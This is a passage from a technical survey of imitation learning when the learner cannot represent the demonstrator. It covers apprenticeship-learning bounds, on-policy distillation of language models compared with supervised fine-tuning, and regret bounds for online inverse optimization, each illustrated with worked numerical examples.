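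This error depends on the reward class as well as the policy class. In the start-button example, if the only candidate reward is 1 for each step in which the machine runs, "always press" matches the demonstrator and v = 0, although it disagrees with 98% of the demonstrated actions. Suppose the reward class also includes a second feature that counts the steps without a press, and the two features have unknown non-negative weights that sum to one. The demonstrator's totals are then (50, 49), compared with (50, 0) for "always press" and (0, 50) for "always wait". The best mixture of these two policies presses in 51% of episodes and trails the demonstrator by 24.5 on each feature. A larger reward class is more likely to contain the true reward, but it can also increase the error by requiring the learner to match the demonstrator on rewards that don't matter.

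The statistical cost is low. For a finite reward class and known dynamics, the finite-class argument applies to the rewards instead of the policies. With M candidate rewards between 0 and 1 per step and n demonstrations, a learner that minimizes its worst estimated gap satisfies

V(demonstrator) − V(learner) ≤ best-in-class error + 2H·√( log(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

With a thousand rewards and H = 50, about 2,100 demonstrations reduce the second term to 5, regardless of the number of policies. Behaviour cloning needed about 5.3 million for the corresponding term with a thousand policies. The best-in-class error is also not multiplied by H², because the game measures lost value directly.

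*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* gives a guarantee that holds when the reward can be any bounded function. Its algorithm, STILE, compares policies by how often they visit each state-action pair. No finite sample can estimate the demonstrator's value under all bounded rewards at once, so STILE uses only the rewards that best separate pairs of policies in the class. As a result, the approximation factor is 3 instead of 1, and the number of demonstrations needed depends on the logarithm of the number of policies.

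STILE's benchmark is also much harder to meet. In the start-button example, "always press" shares only one of 50 state-action pairs with the demonstrator, and the bound is about 294 for a quantity that cannot exceed 50. Comparing all pairs of policies is infeasible for large classes.

### Local search from demonstrated states

MWAL's second step is harder with a restricted policy class, because the learner has to find the best policy in the class for each reward. This is agnostic reinforcement learning, which can take exponentially many episodes. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* proposes GUITAR, an algorithm that replaces the full search with a local one. GUITAR assumes that the learner can start episodes in chosen states, such as those in the demonstrations.

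GUITAR alternates between updating the reward with a no-regret algorithm and improving the policy. To improve the policy, it works backwards from the last step. At each step, it starts the learner in states that the demonstrator visited at that step and picks the policy in the class whose actions there lead to the most reward, given the policies it has already chosen for later steps.

The guarantee depends on how much the class restricts these local improvements. Let the gain of an action be the extra reward from taking it once and then continuing with the current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. For a given policy and reward, the completeness error is

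average over demonstrated states of the largest gain of any action − largest average gain of any policy in the class on the same states.

The reward-agnostic policy completeness error, ε_Π, is the largest value of this difference over all policies and rewards in their classes. It can be zero even if the policy class does not contain the demonstrator, as long as some policy in the class always chooses equally good actions.

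With unlimited demonstrations, the theorem states that

V(demonstrator) − V(learner) ≤ H·ε_Π + H²·ε + H·√( log M / n ),

where ε is the accuracy of the local search, M the number of rewards in the class and n the number of reward updates. For H = 50, ε_Π = 0.05, ε = 0.0004, a thousand rewards and 10,000 updates, the terms are 2.5, 1 and 1.3.

The paper calls a class approximately complete if ε_Π stays bounded as H grows. This avoids quadratic growth, but values are at most H, so the bound is vacuous at ε_Π = 1. The suggested accuracy of ε = 1/H also makes the second term equal to H. A useful guarantee requires ε_Π well below 1 and ε well below 1/H.

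In the start-button example with two features, ε_Π is 0.49. The worst case gives both features a weight of 0.5. Pressing at the first step then gains 24.5 over waiting, and each later press loses 0.5. An unrestricted learner would press only at the first step, for an average gain of 24.5/50 = 0.49 over "always wait". "Always press" would gain the same 24.5 at the first step but lose it over the other 49. The first term of the bound is therefore 24.5, the same as the best-in-class error of the game. GUITAR would do better because it can pick a different policy for each step, pressing first and waiting afterwards.

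The bound is similarly pessimistic on the ski mountain. The local search takes the easy route and trails the demonstrator by only 1. But no policy in the class makes the turn, which would gain 49 in one of the 50 demonstrated states, so ε_Π is 49/50 = 0.98 and the bound is at least 49. The paper acknowledges that its condition does not capture whether a policy can recover from its mistakes.

### Which states to start from

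A learner gains little from practising in states it cannot reach. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* argues that the starting states should cover those visited by the policy that solves the game within the class. Nobody knows this policy in advance, so the paper suggests adding recordings of another policy that the learner can execute, such as earlier suboptimal runs of the same robot.

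In the finite-sample theorem, extra recordings improve the bound only in a narrow range. They shrink a sampling term but multiply the misspecification error by a coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the demonstrator visits a state to how often the recorded policy does. With a thousand policies, a thousand rewards, 50 demonstrated state-action pairs and 100,000 recorded ones, the bound improves only if this coefficient is below about 1.56. Even this figure is uncertain, because the proof treats a limit on the average gain as if it applied to the gain in each state.

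The experiments give stronger support. They compared three versions of the same algorithm that differed only in where training episodes started. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze in which a barrier kept it from following the demonstrator's route. The demonstrator earned 1.0, while the learner could earn at most 0.9 by a different route. Each version had 100,000 state-action pairs from the demonstrator. Over ten runs, the version that started from states on the learner's possible route solved the maze, while those that started from the demonstrator's states or the normal starting position failed.

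The successful version had a large advantage, because its 100,000 starting states came from a policy already trained to solve the blocked maze. The experiment shows that good starting states help, but not how to find them. The designers also restricted the learned reward to depend only on the robot's horizontal position. Otherwise, the opponent could have rewarded the blocked corridor, where the learner could never match the demonstrator.

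In another test, the learner's body differed from the demonstrator's, with leg segments up to 50% thicker and different joint ranges. The learner couldn't start from demonstrated states, but starting from states from a policy trained on the new body sped up learning compared with normal starts. Full coverage wasn't always necessary. In a larger maze without added misspecification, starting from trajectories shorter than 500 steps worked as well as using all of them, but starting from the longer ones failed.

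### Faster rates with regularization

In the bounds so far, the sampling error shrinks as 1/√n. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, obtain a faster rate for adversarial imitation learning, in which the learner trains a reward to tell its own behaviour from the demonstrator's. They add two penalties to the game, one that grows with the square of the reward and one that grows as the learner's policy moves away from a fixed reference policy. With N demonstrations and K episodes of interaction, the gap in the penalized game is of order 1/N + 1/K, up to logarithmic factors.

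The quadratic penalty on the reward explains the faster rate for demonstrations. Without a penalty, the opponent's payoff is linear in the reward, so an estimation error e can change the outcome in proportion to e. With a penalty of (α/2)·r², the same error moves the best reward r by only e/α, which lowers the opponent's payoff by e²/(2α). Since e is of order 1/√N, this loss is of order 1/N. The penalty on the policy has a similar effect on planning errors.

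The demonstrator may be suboptimal and may randomize, and the learner does not need to know the dynamics. But the reward class must be convex and limited in size, and the learner's class of value functions must be able to represent the result of planning one step ahead under any reward in the reward class. The number of episodes grows like H⁵, and both penalties must stay fixed as the data grow.

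The theorem bounds the gap in the penalized game, not the value gap, so, as Zhou and colleagues point out, it doesn't contradict known lower bounds. Those bounds show that when the demonstrator randomizes, reaching a value gap of ε can require on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations.

The 60/40 problem shows the difference. Suppose both penalties have strength 1, the quadratic one weights the demonstrator and the learner equally, and the reference policy is a coin flip. At the solution of the penalized game, the learner plays *a* about 55% of the time, roughly halfway between the demonstrator and the coin flip. If *a* has reward 1 and *b* has reward 0, the learner's expected reward is about 0.05 below the demonstrator's, however many demonstrations it has. Weakening the penalty on the policy would reduce this gap, but the bound on the number of episodes grows in inverse proportion to that penalty.

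## A strong demonstrator and a learner that cannot copy it

Developers often train a small language model to imitate a larger one that it cannot fully reproduce. They rarely know the class of possible rewards, which apprenticeship learning requires. They can collect the large model's answers or look up the probabilities it gives to the small model's own answers. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, argue that looking up probabilities helps mainly when the learner's class does not contain the demonstrator. The learner can then do well without resembling the demonstrator, as long as their differences do not affect the reward.

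### Supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but Zhang and colleagues treat a whole answer as a single action, so H = 1. The prompt x is the context, and each answer y earns a reward between 0 and 1. Errors cannot compound over a single step, so if queries help, they must help for a different reason than they do in DAgger.

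Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the offline method: behaviour cloning with log loss on the demonstrator's answers to a set of prompts.

On-policy distillation is the online method. The learner answers the prompts itself and looks up D(y|x), the probability that the demonstrator assigns to that answer. It minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log π(y|x) − log D(y|x) over the learner's answers.

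Log loss heavily penalizes a learner that gives low probability to what the demonstrator often writes, so a small model has to spread its probability over the demonstrator's whole range. Reverse KL instead penalizes the learner for answers the demonstrator would rarely give. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) point out in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* that this lets a limited learner concentrate on the behaviour it can represent.

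### When the class contains the demonstrator

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether online learning helps in the realizable case. They improved a base model by reinforcement learning and used the result as the demonstrator. The learner started from the same base model, so its network could represent the demonstrator. In one task, Countdown, the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The other tasks were school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and harder ones, with tests that included the AIME competition.

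SFT matched the demonstrator's accuracy on these tasks, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. SFT did much worse with demonstrators outside the class. For Countdown, these demonstrations were ground-truth solutions, and for GSM8K they came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. Training on the larger model's answers also lowered the learner's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than 2 points, compared with at most 0.5 points when the learner trained on the realizable demonstrator's answers.

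The comparison changes more than realizability, because a demonstrator trained from the learner's own base model probably also writes answers that the base model was already likely to produce. Zhang and colleagues did not run on-policy distillation with the outside demonstrators on these tasks, so their experiment shows that SFT gets worse, but they rely on earlier studies for the claim that online learning fixes the problem.

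Online learning can also help when the learner sees only a corrupted version of the demonstrator's policy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that in this setting offline imitation depends exponentially on the horizon, while online imitation avoids this dependence.

### Different answers, similar scores

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values of two policies differ by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. This bound can be very loose for language models. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model with over 600 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its output. Each model gave 14 answers to each of the 60 questions in AIME 2024 and 2025, for a total of 840 answers per model.

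| Measure | Difference between the models |
|---|---|
| Distance between answer lengths, in bins of 5,000 tokens | 30.0% |
| Frequency of "wait" | 29.1% |
| Frequency of "thus" | 24.9% |
| Frequency of "maybe" | 23.3% |
| Accuracy | 5.5% |

The total variation distance between the models is at least the distance between their answer-length distributions, because answers of the same length can still differ. A bound based on total variation therefore cannot guarantee a value gap below 30 points here, although the actual gap is 5.5.

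The bound would be tight for a different reward. If an answer earned 1 whenever its length was one that the demonstrator produces more often than the learner does, the gap would be 30 points. Correctness happens to depend much less on the features in which the two models differ.

Getting closer to the demonstrator does not explain the benefit of online learning either. Zhang and colleagues note that an offline method is already statistically optimal for Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions.

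### A perfect demonstrator with few usable answers

Offline learning can be slow even if the demonstrator never makes a mistake and the class contains a perfect policy. Suppose there are ten equally likely prompts. For each, the demonstrator usually gives a short answer that the learner cannot produce. The learner can choose between two long answers, only one of which is right.

| Answer | Reward | Demonstrator's probability | Available to the learner |
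|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1 | 0.99 | no |
| Right long answer | 1 | 0.01 | yes |
| Wrong long answer | 0 | 0 | yes |

The class contains 2^10 = 1,024 policies, one for each way of choosing the long answers. The demonstrator and the best policy in the class both have value 1. But 99% of demonstrations show the short answer, which gives no information about which long answer is right.

Each demonstration reveals the right long answer to a given prompt with probability 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000. After n demonstrations, the learner still has to guess on an average fraction 0.999^n of the prompts, and half of its guesses are wrong. Its expected value gap is 0.18 after 1,000 demonstrations and 0.05 after 2,300. If the demonstrator always gave the long answer, the learner would need about a hundredth as many demonstrations to reach the same gaps.

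Zhang and colleagues' theorem generalizes this example. Let π* be the best policy in the class, and let C be the largest ratio π*(y|x)/D(y|x) over all prompts and answers. In the example, C = 1/0.01 = 100. For any offline learner, there is a problem with N policies and a perfect demonstrator in which

expected value gap ≥ constant × min( 1, C·log(N)/n ).

The gap in the ten-prompt example shrinks faster than 1/n because all prompts are equally common. In the worst case, some prompts become rarer as n grows. With 10,000 demonstrations, nine of the ten prompts each have probability 0.01 in that case. The expected gap is then about 0.017, while C·log(N)/n is 0.069.

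This barrier disappears if the class contains the demonstrator, because π* can then be the demonstrator, which makes C equal to 1. The barrier is also milder than the one in the 60/40 problem, where no number of demonstrations was enough. Here, enough demonstrations solve the problem because the demonstrator is always right.

A large C does not prove that a task is hard. C is a ratio of the probabilities of whole answers, so small differences in token probabilities multiply. If π* gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the demonstrator does, C is at least about 21,000. Even then, the learner may do well if the demonstrations contain other correct answers that it can produce.

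### What the demonstrator's probabilities add

In the ten-prompt example, an online learner can try either long answer and look up its probability under the demonstrator. One query per prompt is enough, because the answer is right if its probability is 0.01, and the other long answer is right if it is zero. If the prompts arrive at random, the learner needs about 29 queries on average to see all ten, compared with about 2,900 demonstrations to learn every answer offline.

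The advantage can reverse if there are many possible answers. Suppose each prompt has 1,000 long answers and only one is right. The online learner tries about 500 of them on average before finding the right one. The demonstrator gives the right long answer 1% of the time, so an offline learner needs only about 100 demonstrations per prompt.

Liu and colleagues prove a related result for reverse KL that holds even when the class contains the demonstrator. An online learner that sees only the probability the demonstrator assigns to the learner's own answer can need far more samples than one that sees the demonstrator's full distribution. In the worst case, the extra factor grows with the number of actions, unless the class is small or the demonstrator gives reasonable probability to everything the learner might do. Offline learning can avoid this extra factor because the demonstrator's answers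 show which answers it is likely to give.

### Misspecification-reward alignment

Online learning also requires the demonstrator's probabilities to favour policies that earn a high reward. Zhang and colleagues formalize this requirement as misspecification-reward alignment. The learner maximizes J(π), the average of a signal f(D(y|x)) over its own answers, where D(y|x) is the demonstrator's probability of answer y given x. On-policy distillation uses f = log and adds an entropy term, which encourages varied answers.

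For any positive number α, we can split the signal into three parts:

f(D(y|x)) = α·r(x, y) + h(x, y) + b(x).

The first part is proportional to the reward r. The second, h, contains everything else that the demonstrator prefers, such as short answers. The third depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every policy. Averaging over a policy's answers gives

J(π) = α·V(π) + h(π) + constant,

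where h(π) is the policy's average of h. Subtracting this equation for π from the one for π* and rearranging gives

V(π*) − V(π) = [ J(π*) − J(π) + h(π) − h(π*) ] / α.

Suppose training brings J(π) within ε of the highest J in the class. Then J(π*) − J(π) is at most ε. The alignment condition requires h(π) − h(π*) to be at most δ for every policy in the class with J(π) ≥ J(π*) − ε. Therefore

V(π*) − V(π) ≤ (ε + δ)/α.

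The split requires no assumptions, because h can absorb whatever the reward does not explain. The substantive assumption is that δ is small compared with α. This can happen either because the demonstrator's signal closely follows the reward or because the learner cannot satisfy the demonstrator's other preferences. For example, a demonstrator may prefer short answers, but if every policy with a high J has to reason at length, this preference hardly affects the choice among those policies.

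The ten-prompt example satisfies the condition if the signal is the demonstrator's probability capped at 0.01. The signal is then 0.01 for right answers and zero for wrong ones, so α = 0.01 and δ = 0. A policy within ε = 0.001 of the highest J has a value gap of at most 0.1.

### Errors in directions the reward ignores

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the condition with actions that are points (x, y) in a plane. The reward is 1 if y is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Every policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in each direction, so policies differ only in their centres. The demonstrator's centre is (−2, 2), which gives it a value of 0.977.

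In this setting, the reverse KL divergence is half the squared distance between the centres. The learner therefore picks the policy in its class whose centre is closest to the demonstrator's.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed centres | x = 0, any y | x = y |
| Closest centre to (−2, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Reverse KL divergence | 2 | 4 |
| Total variation distance | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Value | 0.977 | 0.5 |

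Neither class contains the demonstrator. Class A gets the horizontal position wrong, which does not affect the reward. In class B, the learner has to compromise between the two coordinates and loses almost half the demonstrator's value. Class B contains better policies. One with its centre at (3, 3) has a value of 0.999, but its reverse KL divergence is 13, so on-policy distillation does not select it.

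The example shows when imitation works under misspecification, but it does not show an advantage for online learning. The KL divergence between these distributions is the same in both directions, so SFT with unlimited demonstrations would produce the same two policies.

### Dependence on the base model

The alignment theorem assumes that the learner can find a policy with a nearly optimal J. Zhang and colleagues prove that a simple method can find one with a limited number of queries. The method draws n answers from the base model, looks up the demonstrator's signal for each, and estimates J for every policy by importance weighting. It then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate and picks the policy with the highest result.

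If the signal lies between −M and M, then with probability at least 1 − p and up to a constant factor,

J(π*) − J(learner) ≤ M·√( C₂·log(N/p)/n ) + M·C₀·log(N/p)/n.

C₀ is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under π* to its probability under the base model. C₂ is the average of the squared ratio over the base model's answers. The demonstrator's coverage C no longer appears in the bound, but the base model must give reasonable probability to the answers of π*. Adding δ to the bound and then dividing by α gives a bound on the value gap.

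Suppose the base model in the ten-prompt example picks either long answer with equal probability. Then C₀ and C₂ are both 2, and M and α are both 0.01 and cancel. With 10,000 queries and 95% confidence, the online bound on the value gap is 0.047, ignoring constants. This is close to the offline lower bound of 0.069, so the two bounds do not clearly separate the methods at C = 100. At C = 10,000, the offline lower bound reaches its maximum of 1, again ignoring the constant, while the online bound stays the same. If each prompt instead has 1,000 equally likely long answers, both base-model coefficients rise to 1,000 and the online bound becomes vacuous.

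The theorem does not cover the usual logarithmic signal unless the demonstrator's probabilities stay away from zero. Its method also queries only answers from the original base model, so the theorem does not show that the learner needs to keep generating new answers as it improves. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) tested this by sampling answers once from the untrained learner and reusing them throughout training. This worked better than standard on-policy distillation when the learner and demonstrator initially had little overlap.

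Common training methods can also fail to find the policy with the lowest reverse KL, because they often evaluate new policies on answers from earlier versions of the learner. Liu and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the better of two policies performs badly in a state that it almost never reaches. The worse policy often reaches this state, so the better policy looks bad when evaluated on the worse policy's data. If training starts from a random choice between the two, it returns the worse policy at least a quarter of the time.

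Their own algorithm gives less weight to states that the evaluated policy would rarely reach. It guarantees, up to a constant, a reverse KL divergence of at most B times the sum of the lowest divergence in the class and log(N/p)/n. The approximation factor B is at least 1 and limits how much rare, very large divergences can contribute. Even attaining the lowest divergence in the class may guarantee little about value. In class A of the Gaussian example, that divergence is 2, and the standard conversion to total variation, √(2/2), gives a vacuous bound of 1.

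### Two demonstrators for the same learner

Zhang and colleagues tested the alignment condition on a 1.5-billion-parameter learner with two 7-billion-parameter demonstrators. R1-Distill-7B came from the same model family as the learner, and Skywork-7B was R1-Distill-7B with further reinforcement learning. They trained the learner on about 17,000 mathematics problems for 270 steps, with three runs per demonstrator. The learner's average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with Skywork-7B, but only to 27.1% with R1-Distill-7B.

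To estimate the bound (ε + δ)/α, they saved the learner every ten steps and treated the 162 checkpoints as the policy class. For each checkpoint, they measured accuracy and the demonstrators' log probabilities on 600 answers. They then calculated δ for the checkpoints within ε of the highest J and chose the α that gave the smallest bound. Skywork-7B had a smaller bound at every ε, in line with its better results.

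This is weaker support than it seems, because choosing α in this way turns the bound into a restatement of the result. If δ is as small as the condition allows, the bound equals the largest value, over the checkpoints π within ε of the highest J, of

V(π*) − V(π) + [ J(π) − J(π*) + ε ]/α.

The term in brackets is never negative for these checkpoints, so increasing α never makes the bound worse. As α grows, the term disappears, and only the largest value gap among the checkpoints with a high J remains. The estimate therefore uses the true answers to measure whether checkpoints that the demonstrator scores highly are also accurate. Training with each demonstrator probably also produced many of the checkpoints that demonstrator scores highly, in which case the estimate largely repeats the training results.

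A demonstrator's scores can separate right from wrong answers without helping the learner. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) introduced the comparison that Zhang and colleagues reproduced. In another test, the same learner improved with JustRL-1.5B as the demonstrator but not with the larger R1-Distill-7B. Yet a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 75% of the time with R1-Distill-7B and 73% with JustRL-1.5B.

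Li and colleagues suggest, but have not directly tested, that the larger model's signals for individual tokens may partly cancel out, leaving the learner no clear direction for improvement. In the theorem's terms, the problem would then be a large ε rather than a large δ, because training fails to raise J enough. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead attributes success to how well the demonstrator's token-level signal separates correct from incorrect answers. The 75% figure does not settle the question, because it averages the signal over each answer and covers only answers the learner already gives, while alignment concerns the policies that training might reach.

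### When a better demonstrator makes the learner worse

Li and colleagues also used JustRL-1.5B as the learner and R1-Distill-7B as the demonstrator. The demonstrator was slightly more accurate, but training made the learner worse. The learner lost nearly all its gains from earlier reinforcement learning and performed about as well as when it imitated its own weaker, earlier version. *SOD* (2026) similarly reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter learner's accuracy fell when a 14-billion-parameter demonstrator replaced one with 4 billion.

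A small step towards a better demonstrator can backfire, as in the earlier case of the teacher's clever method. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that this can happen even in a single-step problem. The following numbers illustrate their result:

| Action | Reward | Learner | Demonstrator | Learner after one reverse-KL step |
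|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Average reward | | 0.40 | 0.505 | 0.38 |

The learner chooses the mediocre action far more often than the demonstrator does, so the step mainly makes that action less likely. Much of the lost probability moves to the bad action. Agrawal and colleagues recommend an SFT-like loss on states the learner visits. In this example, moving each of the learner's probabilities a tenth of the way towards the demonstrator's would raise the average reward to 0.41.

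### Why the condition cannot certify success in advance

Alignment depends on the true reward, which the learner does not observe. The Gaussian example shows why more queries cannot replace this information. Suppose an action earns 1 when x is negative instead of when y is at least zero. The demonstrator's value is still 0.977. Class A and the demonstrator's probabilities also stay the same, so the learner still chooses the policy centred at (0, 2), but that policy's value falls from 0.977 to 0.5.

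A designer may know enough about the task to rule out such cases. If the reward depends only on the final answer to a mathematics problem, differences in wording do not affect it by themselves. But the designer would also need to know that the learner can change its wording without changing how often it gets the answer right. Class B fails because it ties a coordinate that affects the reward to one that does not.

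Checking some answers against the true reward can reveal misalignment. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) compares the demonstrator's overall signal for each answer with a verified reward and removes answers where the two conflict. It found that such answers made up a substantial share throughout training. This comparison requires a way to check correctness, which a designer can also use to measure the trained learner's value directly. With 600 independent answers, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 5.5 points at 95% confidence, without any assumption about alignment.

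## Inferring the reward when no reward fits the demonstrations

A designer who cannot check answers against the true reward can try to infer that reward from the demonstrations and then optimize it. Inverse optimization does this for single choices from a set of options, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does it for tasks with many steps. In the apprenticeship game, the reward was used only to train the policy. When the reward is the output, the learner needs a way to evaluate it, and the usual losses give conflicting results when the demonstrator is inconsistent.

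### Four losses for an inferred reward

Suppose the demonstrator picks action x from a menu. The true reward is r, and the learner has inferred a reward r̂, under which â is the best action on the menu.

| Loss | Definition | What the learner must know |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimality loss | r̂(â) − r̂(x) | the menu and the demonstrated action |
| Prediction error | 1 if â differs from x, otherwise 0 | the same |
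| Log loss | −log of the probability of x, if the demonstrator picks each action a with probability proportional to exp(β·r̂(a)) | also β, the demonstrator's consistency |
| Value lost | r(x) − r(â) | the true reward |

*Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (2015) proposed the suboptimality loss as an alternative to several other losses, including one based on prediction. When rewards are linear in known attributes, this loss is convex and therefore easy to minimize.

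If the prediction is correct (â = x), the suboptimality loss and the value lost are both zero. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average of each is therefore at most the rate of prediction errors. Bounding the error rate by the suboptimality loss requires a margin. If r̂ rates its best action at least γ above every other action on every menu, each wrong prediction adds at least γ to the suboptimality loss, so the error rate is at most the average suboptimality loss divided by γ.

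A small log loss also implies that the other three are small. The log loss is at least β times the suboptimality loss. When the prediction is wrong, the model gives the demonstrated action a probability of at most 1/2, so the log loss on that demonstration is at least log 2, or about 0.69. But no reward achieves a small log loss if the demonstrator is inconsistent. For someone who picks x 70% of the time and y 30%, the lowest possible log loss is 0.61, which guarantees only that the prediction error is below 0.89.

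A small suboptimality loss, by itself, implies nothing about the value lost.

### The empty reward

Suppose this 70/30 demonstrator always faces the same menu, and the learner considers rewards of t for x and −t for y. If t is positive, the demonstrator gives up 2t whenever they pick y, so the average suboptimality loss is 0.6t. If t is negative, they give up 2|t| whenever they pick x, and the average is 1.4|t|. The minimum is at t = 0, where both actions have the same reward.

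In the table, the true reward is 1 for the better action and −1 for the other, β is 1, and a learner with t = 0 picks each action with probability 1/2.

| Inferred t | Suboptimality loss | Prediction error | Log loss | Value lost if x is better | Value lost if y is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.53 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.61 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
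| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.73 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

A constant reward has zero suboptimality loss for any demonstrator, because it makes all actions equally good. If the reward class contains a constant reward, the best-in-class error is zero, and a learner can satisfy an agnostic bound on the excess suboptimality loss by choosing the constant reward without looking at the data.

Fixing |t| = 1 rules out the empty reward and selects x, with a loss of 0.6 instead of 1.4. This choice is right only if the more frequent action is the better one, but the demonstrations cannot confirm that because they are also compatible with the opposite reward. Fixing the size of the reward also makes the problem harder to solve when there are many attributes, because the allowed weights no longer form a convex set.

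In *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization*, Bärmann, Martin and colleagues (2018) instead consider non-negative weights that sum to one. This set is convex and excludes zero, but it can still contain a reward that is constant on every observed menu. In one of their examples, the true reward depends only on the second of two attributes, and no available action has any of the first. Weights of (0.99, 0.01) lead to optimal actions even though they put almost all the weight on the wrong attribute. Weights of (1, 0) also have zero suboptimality loss, but they give every action the same reward.

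Log loss does not select the empty reward, but it determines only the product β·t, so the best fit is t = 0.42 if β = 1 and t = 0.21 if β = 2.

### Regret in online inverse optimization

Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider introduced an online version of the problem in 2017. In each round, the learner sees a menu and recommends the action that is best under its current weights ĉ. It then sees the demonstrator's action x and updates the weights. Its regret is the total value lost under the true weights c, that is, the sum of c·(x − â) over all rounds. The learner never observes any of these terms, but it can still control their sum because of an identity:

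(ĉ − c)·(â − x) = suboptimality loss under ĉ + value lost under c.

The learner knows the vector â − x after each round, so it can treat the left side as an ordinary online learning problem with linear losses. The suboptimality loss is never negative, so a bound on the total of the left side also bounds the total value lost. The empty reward ĉ = 0 gets no advantage here, because it makes the left side equal to the value lost by whatever action the learner recommended.

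One of the algorithms is a version of multiplicative weights. It lowers the weight of an attribute when the learner's action had more of it than the demonstrator's. With n attributes, Bärmann and colleagues bound the average value lost over T rounds by

2K·√( log n / T ),

where K is the largest difference between two actions on the same menu in any attribute. For ten attributes, K = 1 and 10,000 rounds, this is 0.03.

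The bound on the value lost relative to the demonstrator holds for any sequence of demonstrated actions, even suboptimal ones, and for every weight vector in the class at once, as in the apprenticeship game. If the true reward is nonlinear but within e of some linear reward in the class, the bound grows by at most 2e per round.

The 70/30 example shows how this works when no reward fits. A learner that takes small gradient steps of constant size and starts with t half a step above zero recommends x until the demonstrator picks y, which moves t to half a step below zero. It then recommends y until the demonstrator picks x. In the long run, t is positive 70% of the time, so the learner matches the demonstrator's frequencies and on average loses nothing under either reward.

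However, the average of these estimates is slightly positive, so a learner that acts on it always plays x and loses 0.6 per round if y is better. Averaging the weights therefore breaks the guarantee, even though it keeps the suboptimality loss close to zero. To preserve the guarantee for independent menus, the learner can act on the weights from a randomly chosen round, as in the earlier online-to-batch conversion.

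### Faster rates and suboptimal demonstrators

In 2021, Gollapudi and coauthors reduced the regret to order n·log T for optimal demonstrators, but their method slows down as rounds accumulate. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, achieved the same order with a method whose computing time per round does not depend on T. With an optimal demonstrator, both terms in the identity are non-negative in every round, so the square of its left side is at most a constant times the left side itself. The online Newton step, a second-order method, can exploit this bound.

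For suboptimal demonstrators, they use a method that runs several Newton steps with different learning rates in parallel. Its regret is of order

n·log T + √( Δ·n·log T ),

where Δ is the total value the demonstrator loses relative to the best action on each menu. The method does not need to know Δ. The regret still compares the learner with the demonstrator, so the gap to the best actions is larger by Δ. Sakaue and colleagues point out that no learner can promise to match the best actions regardless of the demonstrations, because a demonstrator who always makes the same uninformative choice reveals nothing about the reward.

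If the demonstrator loses δ in every round, the regret per round is of order

n·log T/T + √( δ·n·log T/T ).

This bound has the same form as the agnostic classification bound, with δ in place of the best-in-class error. For ten attributes and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, it is 0.009 when δ = 0, 0.019 when δ = 0.01 and 0.040 when δ = 0.1.

The same paper converts the method to independent data by averaging the weights. The resulting guarantee bounds the excess suboptimality loss but not the value lost, so it does not rule out the failure in the 70/30 example.

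### Bounds that do not grow with the number of rounds

Gollapudi and coauthors also gave a bound that does not depend on T, but it grows faster than exponentially with the number of attributes, d. Three papers from August to October 2026 gave bounds that grow at most linearly with d, for menus of any shape. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) obtained a total loss proportional to d, with a method that also works for many non-linear reward classes. The method covers the reward class with a finite set of candidate rewards at each of several accuracy levels. Each candidate votes for the actions whose reward under it is close enough to the best, and the learner recommends the action with the largest weighted vote. After seeing the demonstration, the learner deletes the candidates that did not vote for the demonstrated action and doubles the weight of those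 that voted for it but not for the recommended action.

The total weight never increases. At each accuracy level, some candidate close to the true reward always remains, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake larger than that level. Since the candidate's weight cannot exceed the total, the learner can make only a limited number of such mistakes.

A softer version of the update handles suboptimal demonstrators. For any η between 0 and 1, the learner's total gap to the best actions is at most (1 + η)·Δ plus a term of order d/η, up to logarithms, where Δ is the demonstrator's own total gap. The learner's gap therefore exceeds the demonstrator's by at most η·Δ plus the same d/η term. Choosing η to minimize this excess gives order √(d·Δ), close to the result of Sakaue and colleagues, but requires a rough estimate of Δ in advance.

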